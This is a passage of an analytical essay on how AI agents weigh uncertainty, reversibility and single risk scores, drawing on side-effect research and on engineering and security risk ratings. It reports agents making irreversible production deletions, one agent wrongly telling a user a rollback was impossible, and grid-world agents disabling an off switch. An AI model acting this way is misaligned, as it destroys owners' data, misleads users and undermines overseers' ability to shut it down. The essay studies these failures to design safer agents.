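American intelligence agencies follow a similar convention under Intelligence Community Directive 203, their standard for written analysis. The directive sets out seven bands of likelihood, and a 2% chance falls in the lowest, "almost no chance", which covers 1% to 5%. Analysts who also state a confidence level must not put it in the same sentence as the likelihood, so that readers don't confuse "high confidence" with "high probability". The climate and intelligence scales define their terms differently, so "very likely" means at least 90% in a climate report but 80% to 95% in an intelligence report.

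Readers often misunderstand probability words such as "very likely" even when a report defines them. In 2009, David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por tested sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and found that people read the words as closer to 50% than the panel intended. People's readings also varied with their views on climate change. Printing the numbers beside the words brought the readings closer to the definitions.

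In 2018, Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser argued that "confidence" covers three things: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions differ, and how much new information could change the estimate. In their survey experiments, each of the three affected how national security professionals judged high-stakes decisions. An owner can't tell from a single label such as "low confidence" which of the three is the problem, and only the third bears directly on whether to look further. An agent can avoid this difficulty by reporting the evidence along with the probability, as in "2%, from 1 volume in use out of 50".

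### One uncertainty score and one threshold

Many agents use a much simpler signal. Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026), in *ReDAct*, gave an agent a small, cheap language model and a large, expensive one. The small model proposes each action. If its uncertainty is above a threshold, the large model takes over that step and decides for itself. The best-performing measure of uncertainty was

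U = −(1/L) × Σ log p(token)

where L is the number of tokens in the proposed action and p(token) is the probability the small model gave to each. A high U means that the model found its own wording hard to predict.

In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the large model handled about 15% of the steps, and the agent succeeded about as often as when the large model handled all of them. With one pair of models, running the tests cost $15.39 instead of $52.44. Deferring to the large model based on uncertainty produced more successes than deferring at random.

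The signal is useful but weak. Piatrashyn and colleagues had another model label 2,411 steps as correct or incorrect. Given one step of each kind, the score above would rank the incorrect one as more uncertain about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The small model also tended to become uncertain late, after it had gone wrong, so many of the calls to the large model came when the large model could do less to help.

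Piatrashyn and colleagues set the threshold so that the agent would call the large model about five times per task on average. They motivate the method with mistakes that can't be undone, such as stepping onto lava in a grid world, but the threshold doesn't depend on how bad a mistake would be, so it is the same for a harmless step.

The score also doesn't measure how much evidence supports the prediction. A model may find "delete the volume" very easy to predict whether it has read 10,000 records or one file name. Nor does the score measure how much the large model would help. If neither model can find out whether the volume is in use, the large model's answer may be no better than the first, but asking the owner would resolve the question.

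A threshold based on costs would need an estimated chance of error in place of U, as well as the cost of a second opinion and the share of errors it would correct. Suppose a call to the large model costs 1 point and corrects half of the small model's mistakes. The call is then worthwhile above a 10% chance of error for a step where a mistake costs 20 points, and above 0.05% for a deletion that could lose 4,000 points.

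## Whether reversibility is already counted in expected utility

Saving a copy of the storage volume before deleting it raises the score from 18 to 89. Expected utility has no term for reversibility, but the whole increase comes from the owner being able to get her data back.

The copy is an easy case because the agent knows how bad a mistake would be with and without it. An irreversible action can also do harm by preventing someone from acting on what they learn later.

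### Acting now or waiting

Suppose the agent can convert a customer archive to a new format but can't convert it back. Converting now gains 30 points this month. Next month the company will choose new software, and the converted archive will then either gain another 100 points or lose 100, with equal chance. The agent could instead wait for the company's choice and convert only if doing so would gain the 100 points.

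| Plan | This month | Next month, good news | Next month, bad news | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convert now | 30 | 100 | −100 | 30 |
| Wait, then decide | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Convert now, if undoing were free | 30 | 100 | 0 | 80 |

An agent that scores one step at a time gives 30 points to converting the archive and 0 to waiting, because waiting earns nothing in itself. It therefore converts the archive and earns 20 fewer points on average than it could have.

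The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published this argument in 1974, writing about the development of wild land, and Claude Henry published a similar one the same year. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open its option value. Here it is 50 points, and all of it depends on the news. If there were only a 50% chance that the company would decide by next month, waiting would score 25 and the agent should convert now. Waiting is better only if that chance is above 60%.

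The last row of the table shows what reversibility would be worth. If undoing the conversion loses c points, converting now scores 80 − c/2, as long as c is below 100. The agent should convert immediately if c is below 60. If c is between 60 and 100, waiting is better, although an agent that had already converted would still undo the conversion after bad news.

### When a penalty counts the same thing twice

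A calculation that follows each plan through next month's choice gives 30 for converting and 50 for waiting, without a separate term for irreversibility. Adding a penalty to those figures would count irreversibility twice. Suppose converting now gains 60 points this month instead of 30. Converting then scores 60 and waiting still scores 50, so the agent should convert. If the designer also subtracts 50 points because the conversion is irreversible, converting scores 10, and the agent waits when it shouldn't.

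The same penalty would be right for an agent that scores one step at a time, because that agent undervalues waiting by 50 points. Subtracting 50 points from the score for converting restores the true difference between the two options. With the penalty, the agent would wait when this month's gain is 30 and convert when it is 60. Whether a penalty corrects or distorts the score therefore depends on how many future steps the rest of the score includes. An operator who gives an agent a better planner may have to remove a penalty that used to work.

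Supporters of expected utility are right that the full calculation already counts reversibility, but few agents can do it. An agent would need to list its later choices, estimate the chance of each piece of news it might get before making them, and have some idea of what its owners will want by then. The storage agent can estimate what the data would cost to replace, but nobody has told it that a lawyer may ask for the volume in March or that a buyer for the company may want to see old records.

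In principle, the agent can give such possibilities a probability too. If it assigns a 1% chance to somebody needing the contents for a purpose nobody has mentioned, with a loss of 3,000 points if that happens, the score for deletion drops from 18 to −12. At 0.5%, the score is 3 and deletion is worth doing. The agent has no records to help it choose between 1% and 0.5%, so its decision depends on a guess.

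### Measuring what remains reachable

Researchers in reinforcement learning have tried to replace that guess with something an agent can calculate, which is how much an action reduces what it could do afterwards. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty β × d from the reward for the task, where

d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(b; s) − R(a; s), 0)

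Here a is the state after the action, b is the state if the agent had done nothing, and the sum runs over all N possible states s. R(x; y) is how easily the agent could get from x to y, from 0 (never) to 1 (certainly). The penalty is the average loss of reachability. They prefer a penalty to a ban because some irreversible steps are necessary, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette, while others are avoidable, such as breaking a vase while crossing a room.

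Suppose a company has three volumes, each either present or deleted, which makes eight possible states. With all three present, the agent can reach all eight. If it permanently deletes one, it can reach only four, and d is 0.5. If it deletes two, it can reach only two, and d is 0.75. If it can restore every volume from a copy, d is 0. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the state it would otherwise have been in, gives the maximum penalty for one deletion and for two. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent using that measure has no reason to avoid breaking more vases after it has broken one.

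Relative reachability is still a poor guide to harm. It gives the same penalty for deleting a customer database as for deleting an empty test volume. If the penalty is applied step by step, each further deletion adds half as much as the previous one, so the eleventh adds less than 0.0005. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight, perhaps using human feedback, but the designer then has to find out what people care about, which the measure was meant to avoid.

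The results also depend on what the agent compares the world with. In one simulation, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi to a hungry person. An agent that compared the world with its starting state took the sushi off the belt to keep the person from eating it, because eating it is irreversible. In another, an agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt. When it compared the world with one in which it had never acted, it rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back to be broken.

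Comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step prevented both problems, provided the agent also projected the delayed effects of each action. But this comparison assumes that doing nothing is harmless. If the agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing at almost any moment leads to a crash that would spill coffee over the seats, so the agent would receive no penalty for spilling the coffee itself.

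All these tests took place in tiny grid worlds. Computing the exact measure requires knowing how reachable every state is from every other, and a simulator to work out what would have happened otherwise. No agent could calculate that for a company's computers.

### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. They start from the problem that designers often specify the wrong reward and correct it later, which doesn't help if the agent has already destroyed something the correct reward depends on. The agent doesn't know the correct reward, but it can try to stay able to pursue many different ones. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives it the reward

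R − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(nothing)

R is the reward for the task. Each Qᵢ measures how well the agent could pursue some other goal i after taking the action or after doing nothing. The weight λ roughly reflects how much the designer distrusts R.

Suppose the operator has told the storage agent only that freeing space is worth 100 points and a copy costs 5, and has not mentioned the 4,000. The agent also tracks three other goals: answering an audit, rebuilding last year's accounts and tidying logs. It could earn 10 points on each if it did nothing. Deleting the volume without a copy makes the first two impossible, so the changes total 20 out of 30. Saving a copy before deleting makes those two only slightly harder, at 9 points each, so the changes total 2 out of 30. With λ at 30, deleting at once scores 80 and copying first scores 93. The agent therefore makes the copy, even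 though nobody told it that losing data was bad.

In that example, someone chose relevant goals. Turner and colleagues generated goals at random and found that as few as five could be enough, because actions that interfere with one goal tend to interfere with many. They tested the method in five small grid worlds, where the side effects included pushing a crate into a corner and disabling an off switch. A version that planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world behaved well in all five worlds. Krakovna and colleagues' original version of relative reachability failed in two.

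The off-switch failures came from details of how the penalty was calculated. In this test, the agent would be shut down after two steps unless it disabled the switch. A version without a model to look ahead compared outcomes only at the next step, when the agent would still be running either way. For a goal that gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on, the penalty for disabling the switch was therefore 1. It would have been 250 if the comparison had been with actually being shut down. Versions that penalised only losses of ability also disabled the switch, because avoiding shutdown increases what an agent can do.

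Penalising every change, including gains, fixes this when the agent looks far enough ahead. But as Krakovna and colleagues note, it can discourage an agent from making changes that people want. Too large a penalty also stops the agent from completing its task. When the penalty's weight, λ, was above 1, the agents never reached their goal, because reaching it ended the episode and left them unable to do anything else.

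An extension, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), lets designers use any scoring functions in place of the Qs and adjusts λ while the agent is running. It guarantees a limit on how often undesirable outcomes occur over the long run. That limit isn't enough for rare deletions that could each lose 4,000 points, because it doesn't restrict the size of a single loss.

### Classifying actions by how people can undo them

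Designers of tool-using agents usually take a simpler approach and label each tool. Waghmare and Sufi use five classes. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses four, for agents whose users change their instructions halfway through a task. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses tiers to decide which calls to block. The three schemes correspond closely.

| Five classes | Four classes | POLAR's tiers | Storage example |
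|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Idempotent | None needed | Reading the access log |
| Restorable | Reversible | Another tool exactly reverses it, or it can be undone while a stated condition holds | Detaching the volume, which the agent can attach again |
| Compensable | Compensable | Another tool partly makes up for it, at a stated loss | Cancelling a storage plan that the company can buy back for a fee |
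| Hard to recover | – | – | Deleting a volume that only the provider's staff can restore |
| Irreversible | Irreversible | It uses something up, or has effects outside the system | Deleting the only copy, or emailing it to a stranger |

(In computing, "idempotent" normally means that doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once. That is also true of deleting a volume, so Zhai and colleagues have to add that an idempotent action leaves the world unchanged.)

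"Restorable" is the most important label to get right, because Waghmare and Sufi suggest that an agent may take restorable actions first and tell its owner afterwards. They apply the label only if someone has recorded the earlier state in full, the agent can write it back without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it, since a backup doesn't undo a disclosure.

They labelled 536 tools from 20 servers, with help from AI. Of the 203 tools that change anything, they classed 115 as irreversible. They then compared their labels with those that tool makers supply under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. Makers can mark a tool as read-only, as destructive or as reaching outside the system. Among the 481 tools with comparable information, the makers' marks implied a different class from the registry's for 118, about a quarter. If an agent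 had to ask before any action classed as compensable or worse, 20 tools that need approval under the registry would run without it under the makers' marks, and 41 that don't need approval under the registry would require it.

The registry's labels may be wrong. Sufi reviewed a sample of them, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches, and 75 of his 148 ratings matched the registry's. He rated 67 tools as harder to undo than the registry did and six as easier. The sample included all 31 tools that the registry called restorable, and he kept that label for only one. Sufi is a coauthor, so his review is not independent, and some of the disagreement is about whether to count outsiders who might notice a change. Still, the results suggest that it is easy to label too many tools restorable.

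Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether undoing works. In one test, an agent edited a file, a colleague then edited a different paragraph, and the researchers restored the saved original. This removed the agent's mistake but also erased the colleague's work, in all four versions of the file. A procedure that merged the changes kept the colleague's paragraph, and when both edits affected the same line, it left the file for a person to resolve. In a database test, someone added a row to a table the agent had created. Removing the table returned the database to exactly its earlier state but destroyed the new row.

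An action can therefore become harder to reverse simply because other people keep working. Reversibility also depends on the software. When the researchers closed a browser tab and reopened it, unsaved text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a richer editor was lost in all three.

### Changes of mind and blocked calls

A proof by Zhai and colleagues bears on the complaint that agents don't know what their owners will want later. They show that if a new instruction conflicts with a compensable action the agent has already taken, some cost is unavoidable, and that if it conflicts with an irreversible one, the agent can't fully satisfy the instruction. This follows directly from how the classes of action are defined. Better planning can't remove these costs once the agent has acted, so designers should make tool actions easier to undo or put irreversible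 steps last, which keeps the option value of waiting.

They tested this in simulations of tasks such as planning an event, where a new instruction contradicted something the agent had already done. One method went back to the earliest conflicting action, compensated for it and continued from there. Another undid everything and started again. A language model scored the first method's results 3.07 out of 5 and the second's 3.17, too close to show that either was better, but the first method discarded 0.78 completed steps per run and the second 11.41. An agent that knew the final instructions from the start scored 3.79.

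Kang and colleagues combine a hard limit, of the kind that no gain can outweigh, with a running total. Before an agent changes anything, POLAR searches hand-written rules for a sequence of steps that would undo the change. Each step u gets a score φ(u) between 0 and 1. For example, a step that recovers everything except a 10% fee scores 0.9 if the rule's author fully trusts the rule. POLAR then calculates

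hard limit: the lowest φ(u) must be at least 0.80

cumulative loss: Σ (1 − φ(u)) × w(u)

where w(u) is the weight of whatever the step fails to recover. If several sequences pass the limit, POLAR keeps the one with the smallest cumulative loss.

The hard limit stops nineteen good steps from making up for one that can't be undone, as they could if the scores were averaged. But the cumulative loss never blocks a sequence, because it only affects the choice among sequences that have already passed the limit. A sequence of twenty steps at 0.9 therefore passes as easily as a single step at 0.9, even though the fees add up.

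POLAR scores how recoverable an action is, but not how much harm it does or whether the customer asked for it. In simulated customer service with six language models, it improved the average task score in eight of 18 combinations of model and industry. Four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on airline tasks. In retail, gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR had blocked 150 of that model's attempts to process returns, even though a return can be what the customer wants.

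The airline gains may not come from judging reversibility. Kang and colleagues also tried a version that recognised only exact inverses. No airline tool has an exact inverse, so this version refused nearly every change. It still gained 0.087 over its baseline, compared with 0.080 for the full system. The task scores don't measure how much harm either version prevented.

### Two deletions that people could undo

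The agent in the PocketOS case of April 2026 was the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to LatestLY's *AI Goes Rogue!* (2026). PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the deletion took one command and nine seconds, with no request for confirmation. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, began helping them rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

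The loss looked permanent at that point. By 4 May, Railway had restored the data, so Wicho (2026), in *Cruce de cables*, called the loss "fortunately temporary". The deletion was hard to recover on the five-class scale because PocketOS depended on another company's staff. Even a full recovery didn't undo the days without bookings or the hours spent rebuilding them. An expected utility should include that interim harm as well as the chance of permanent loss.

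The agent later told Crane that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but if this one is right, the agent was wrong about what the command would affect. An agent using a single score would have approved the command because its estimate of the chance of harm was so low. A rule that required approval for every deletion of this kind would have stopped the command, because the rule doesn't use the agent's estimate. This is a good reason to record reversibility separately, even though a perfect calculation would make that unnecessary.

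In the Replit case of July 2025, the agent underestimated reversibility when it wrongly told the user that a rollback was impossible. A user who had believed it might have rebuilt the data by hand or given up on it. Overestimating reversibility is usually worse. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season, and the show could not air.

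The score of 89 for copying before deleting assumes the copy works. If it works with probability r, and a failed copy leaves the loss at 4,000, copying scores 13 + 76r. This beats asking the owner, which scores 68, only if r is above about 72%. At 70%, copying scores 66.2, so asking is slightly better. The agent could instead make the copy and test restoring it, then delete the volume if the test works and ask the owner if it fails. With r still at 70%, this plan scores about 81 before subtracting the cost of the test, so the test is worth running if it costs less than about 13 points.

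A time limit for undoing needs the same kind of estimate. Suppose the provider keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours, and the disruption of restoring one counts as a loss of 100 points. If there is a 70% chance that someone would notice a wrongful deletion in that time, deleting at once scores about 73. If the company reads the volume only once a quarter, the chance is about 2%, and deleting scores just under 20. The same policy adds about 55 points to the score in the first case and less than 2 in the second.

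The 48-hour limit can also make inaction irreversible. Suppose the agent discovers, 40 hours after deleting a volume, that a customer was using it, and the owner is on a twelve-hour flight. If the agent waits for her permission, the provider will erase the data before she lands, but if the agent restores the volume without asking, she can delete it again the next day.

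## How single risk scores have performed in engineering and security

Safety engineers, car makers and security teams merge likelihood, severity and similar estimates into single scores. Some of these scores have been in use for decades, and their errors are now well known.

### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with bands of likelihood on one side and bands of severity on the other. People place each hazard in a cell, and the cell's colour determines what they do about it. In the oil and gas industry, according to JPT, green hazards are acceptable, yellow ones should be monitored, and red ones must be reduced. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* presents the grid as a screening tool for deciding which hazards to treat first.

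A matrix for the storage agent might look like this, with losses in points.

| Chance of the loss | Below 500 | 500 to 5,000 | Above 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10% | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 1% to 10% | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Below 1% | Green | Green | Yellow |

Deleting the volume immediately carries a 2% chance of losing 4,000 points, which puts it in the middle cell. Expected losses in that cell range from 5 points (1% of 500) to 500 points (10% of 5,000), and the whole cell is yellow.

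The colours can also rank two jobs in the wrong order. A job with a 1.1% chance of losing 600 points is yellow, and its expected loss is 6.6 points. A job with a 0.9% chance of losing 4,900 points is green, which ranks lower, but its expected loss is 44.1 points, almost seven times as large.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously rank only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, often less than 10%. The other pairs share a rating or come from cells whose ranges overlap. Cox called the loss of detail within a cell range compression, and Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) points out that it affects any score built from ranges. People make it worse by favoring a few ratings. The same article cites an analysis by Douglas Hubbard in which 75%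 of ratings on a five-point scale were 3 or 4. If likelihood and severity ratings both followed that pattern independently, more than half of all hazards would fall in four of the 25 cells of a five-by-five matrix.

Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than random guessing when more likely hazards tend to be less severe. Suppose a simpler matrix splits probability at 50% and loss at 500 points. Hazards that are low on both are green, those that are high on both are red, and the rest are yellow.

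| Hazard | Chance | Loss | Expected loss | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and small | 65% | 100 | 65 | Yellow |
| Moderate on both | 37.5% | 375 | 141 | Green |
| Rare and large | 10% | 650 | 65 | Yellow |

In each row, the chance falls by ten percentage points for every extra 100 points of loss. Every green hazard on that line has a larger expected loss than every yellow one, so when two hazards differ in colour, the matrix always ranks them in the wrong order. A coin toss would be right half the time. Eight to Late (2009) notes that negative correlations of this kind are quite common in practice. An agent's mistakes may well follow the same pattern, with many small ones and a few very large ones.

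Cox then proposed a minimum standard called weak consistency, under which every red hazard must be a larger risk than every green one. The nine-cell matrix above meets this standard, because its green cells contain expected losses up to 50 points and its red cells start at 50. But a yellow hazard can still be a larger risk than a red one. A 0.5% chance of losing 400,000 points is yellow, with an expected loss of 2,000, while an 11% chance of losing 600 is red, with an expected loss of 66. Many matrices have worse problems. JPT reports that most of the oil and gas papers in one review had coloured their matrices inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

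### The risk priority number

Manufacturers use failure mode and effects analysis to look for faults in a product or process before production starts. For each way something could fail, a team rates severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10. A high detection rating means that inspections would probably miss the fault. For many years, teams multiplied the three ratings to get a risk priority number:

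RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

Suppose a car's brakes could fail, which is very serious but rare, and its dashboard could rattle, which is trivial but very common. The brake fault scores 10 × 2 × 5 and the rattle scores 2 × 10 × 5. Both come to 100, so the team can't tell from the score that it should fix the brakes first.

The ratings are ranks, which put things in order without measuring the distances between them. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but not necessarily twice as bad. If an occurrence rating of 2 means one car in a million is faulty and a rating of 10 means one in ten, going from 2 to 10 multiplies the risk priority number (RPN) by 5 and the number of faulty cars by 100,000.

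The ratings show only order, so numbering the ten levels from 0 to 9 instead of 1 to 10 should not change which fault ranks higher. But a fault rated 9, 2 and 5 has an RPN of 90, and a fault rated 4, 4 and 5 has an RPN of 80. Subtracting 1 from every rating changes the products to 32 and 36, which reverses their order. Multiplication also creates many ties, since the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings produce only 120 different products.

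Quality Digest (2020) describes two faults that both have a risk priority number (RPN) of 240. One, rated 10 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 3 for detection, can kill a customer if it gets past inspection. The other, rated 3, 8 and 10, usually gets past inspection but causes only a minor annoyance. The old method partly addressed this problem by requiring attention to any fault with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN. The preview of a manual from the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG, 2008) suggests not using the RPN as the primary means of assessing risk.

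In 2019, the group and its German counterpart, the VDA, published a joint handbook that replaced the RPN with a rating called Action Priority (AIAG, 2019; VDA QMC, 2023). Teams still rate severity, occurrence and detection, but now look up the combination in a table that gives a high, medium or low priority for action. Severity counts most, followed by occurrence and then detection. The American engineering standard for this kind of analysis, SAE International's *J1739* (2021), also includes the method.

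A table avoids the RPN's faulty arithmetic because the people who write it can judge each group of combinations directly. But Action Priority still merges three ratings into one label, and with only three labels it produces more ties than the RPN did. It helps a team decide whether to act, but is less useful for ranking two hundred faults. The handbook also made the ratings less numerical. Quality Digest describes this as an advance, because older manuals had tied occurrence ratings to ranges of failure rates. Critics of risk matrices, by contrast, usually recommend replacing ratings with measured frequencies and losses.

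### Severity scores for software flaws

The US National Vulnerability Database listed 29,004 new security flaws in 2024, far more than most organisations can examine. Many use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to choose which to fix first. An analyst describes a flaw by eight properties, and a formula turns them into a severity score from 0 to 10. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, set out the formulas. In version 3.1, a flaw whose effects stay within one system's security boundary scores

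Impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A))

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Score = Impact + Exploitability, up to a maximum of 10, rounded up to one decimal place

C, I and A measure the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The other four factors reflect how remotely an attacker can work, how complex the attack is, what access it requires and whether a user has to do something. If anyone on the internet can easily exploit a flaw without an account or a user's help, and all three losses are high, Impact is 5.87, Exploitability is 3.89 and the score is 9.8.

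Exploitability measures how easy an attack would be, so the 9.8 is the same whether thousands of attackers are using the flaw or none. The base score also doesn't account for what the affected system does, so a flaw in a test machine with no data scores the same as that flaw in a hospital's records system. Organisations can adjust for this with optional metrics.

Many people nevertheless treat the CVSS score as a measure of risk. Art Manion, who worked on vulnerability analysis at Carnegie Mellon University and contributed to CVSS, wrote in the slides *Desperately Seeking Severity* (2017) that people look for information to make better risk decisions and find approximate severity, "With numbers". TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced* reports the related complaint that too many organisations use base scores to judge their own risk. Rules encouraged this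 too, such as the requirement that merchants handling credit cards show that none of their systems had a flaw scoring 4.0 or more. The documentation for version 3.1 now stresses that CVSS measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk.

The severity ratings are also inconsistent. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), 68% of 59 users rated the same flaws differently when asked again. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for ICS-CERT as of 07/07/2026* (2026) reports 79.4% agreement between two US government bodies. For one flaw, they disagreed about how complex the attack was and whether a user had to take part, which changes the score by about half a point. Changing the formula shifts scores more. Hellsten and colleagues found that versions 2 and 3 differed by an average of 1.52 points across 113 flaws, and by 5.7 points for one of them. Version 4.0 is the newest,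 but version 3.1 is still widely used.

### Severity compared with a forecast

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, compared EPSS with CVSS using only information available 30 days after each flaw's publication. They took the top 5% of flaws by each score and counted how many entered a US government catalogue of known exploited flaws within the next 180 days.

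| Flaws published | Later in the catalogue | Found by CVSS | Possible CVSS range with other tie-breaks | Found by EPSS | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March to December 2025 | 40 | 5 | 3 to 9 | 16 | 21 |
| January to March 2026 | 11 | 4 | 1 to 5 | 3 | 6 |

Choosing 5% of the 2025 flaws at random would have found about two of the 40, so CVSS did somewhat better than chance and EPSS did much better. The 2026 result is too close to favour either score. In the 2025 test, 1,678 of the 1,919 places on the CVSS list went to flaws tied at 9.8. Publication order determined which of the tied flaws were included, so most of the list depended on a tie-breaking rule.

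Both tests used version 4 of EPSS, which version 5 replaced on 15 June 2026. They also measured success by entries in the catalogue, which doesn't include every attack.

Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, were more critical of EPSS. They found that fewer than 20% of 1,226 exploited flaws had ever received a probability above 0.5 before entering the catalogue. A threshold of 0.5 is a demanding test for a forecast of rare events. If a missed attack costs 20 times as much as an unnecessary fix, a team should act at any probability above 1/21, or about 5%. A more serious problem is that 22.4% of the flaws had no EPSS score before they entered the catalogue.

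### Separate questions

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon's CERT Coordination Center proposed replacing the severity number with a decision tree, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). An analyst answers several questions about a flaw, and the answers lead to an action. The tree used by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has four questions:

| Question | Possible answers |
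|---|---|
| Are attackers exploiting the flaw? | No evidence, a public demonstration exists, or yes |
| Could an attacker automate the early steps of an attack? | Yes or no |
| How much control would an attacker gain? | Partial or total |
| How much would an attack harm the organisation's mission and public well-being? | Low, medium or high |

The result is Track, Track*, Attend or Act. Track means fixing the flaw within the normal update schedule, and Act means fixing it as soon as possible. Two organisations can reach different results for the same flaw. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* gives the example of a company whose software includes a faulty library but never uses the faulty part. The flaw is probably not urgent for that company, but the library's maker will want to fix it quickly.

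*Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Householder and colleagues, 2021) presented version 2.0 of SSVC. Since then, according to CERT/CC's *Releases*, SSVC as a whole has used calendar dates for its versions, while each question has its own version number.

Koscinski and colleagues compared SSVC with CVSS, EPSS and a machine-learning score on 600 flaws in Microsoft products. Only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of all four systems. The SSVC results depended heavily on the last question in its decision tree. Of 13 flaws that attackers had exploited, SSVC labelled all of them Act when the researchers set the answer to high, eight when they set it to medium, and none when they set it to low. SSVC is meant to vary in this way because the harm depends on the organisation, but a careless answer can place a flaw that attackers are exploiting among less urgent work.

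Separate questions don't prevent ties either. When Hellsten and colleagues applied SSVC to 659 records from a reconstructed power-grid network, 621 received the label Track. A team can't use that label to decide which of the 621 to handle first, though it might be the right label if few of the flaws were urgent. Neither comparison tested whether organisations that use SSVC suffer fewer attacks, and SSVC's designers described their decision trees as hypotheses that needed testing.

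In a directive of 10 June, CISA (2026) told US federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and defer work on others. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*, agencies no longer have to prioritise flaws by CVSS severity score. Instead, they consider whether the system is publicly reachable, whether attackers have exploited the flaw, whether an attack can be fully automated, and whether it would give the attacker partial or total control. CyberScoop reports that agencies must fix a flaw within three days if it meets all four criteria.

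Hellsten and colleagues suggest merging the measures again, in a weighted sum of CVSS, EPSS and a number for the SSVC label. They call the sum a heuristic, not a validated measure of risk. Their formula uses EPSS on a scale from 0 to 1 and CVSS on a scale from 0 to 10. With equal weights and no rescaling, going from no chance of an attack to certainty would count as much as one extra point of severity. The sum would also count some facts twice, because the researchers derived two of the SSVC answers from the CVSS properties.

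### A 2026 recipe for agents

*Build a Decision-Scoring Skill for Any Agent* (Norris, 2026) describes a procedure from the software company Salesforce that uses a similar score to help a coding agent compare technical designs. The agent researches the options and rates each one as low, medium or high risk on six criteria. It converts these ratings into "confidence" values of 85, 55 and 25 respectively and adds them using fixed weights: 20% each for trust, reliability and operational excellence, 15% each for resource use and cost, and 10% for fairness. The agent must recommend the option with the highest total, with "No narrative override".

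Suppose a team used this method to rate each option for the storage volume under the six headings. Deleting the volume immediately would be high risk for trust, because it might destroy a customer's data, and low risk for everything else. Asking the owner first would be medium risk for operational excellence, resource use and cost, because it takes time, and low risk for the rest.

Delete at once: 0.2 × 25 + 0.8 × 85 = 73

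Ask first: 0.5 × 55 + 0.5 × 85 = 70

The agent would have to recommend immediate deletion. Either of two scoring changes would make asking rank first instead, even with no new facts about the volume. Also counting the possible data loss under reliability would lower deletion's score to 61, and setting the value for high risk at 5 instead of 25 would lower it to 69.

The values are also misnamed. A low-risk rating becomes 85 whether it is based on years of records or a guess, so the total doesn't measure confidence. The agent checks that it recommended the option with the highest total, but this check can't catch a wrong rating.

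The procedure has a good safeguard because people can add options, remove criteria and challenge each rating before the agent calculates anything, and the ratings can be saved with the decision. Norris designed it for choices a team discusses, such as how to package software. It would be much less safe in an agent that acted on the total without anyone reviewing the ratings.

### Whether the scores were badly built

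Supporters of a single number can reasonably say that none of these scores is an expected utility. A risk matrix discards most of the information in its inputs, the risk priority number (RPN) multiplies ranks, and CVSS leaves out the probability of attack. Julian Talbot, a risk consultant, replies to Cox in a similar way, arguing that the tables in Cox's paper were poorly defined.

A calculation with actual probabilities and losses avoids most of the errors. It gives 6.6 and 44.1 points for the two jobs that the matrix put in the wrong order. It can also distinguish the two car faults. Suppose brake failure affects one car in a million and costs $20 million, a dashboard rattle affects one car in ten and costs $50, and inspection catches half of each. The expected loss per car is $10 for the brakes and $2.50 for the rattle. But to calculate those figures, the manufacturer has to put a price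 on a fatal accident, which it didn't have to do when it rated the severity as 10.

Risk matrices can be improved without being abandoned. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) proposes a version for public warnings that starts from probability forecasts and includes a way to check the warnings against what happened. Such checks have been useful for EPSS, which is a single number but can be compared with later attacks and improved because it estimates one well-defined quantity.

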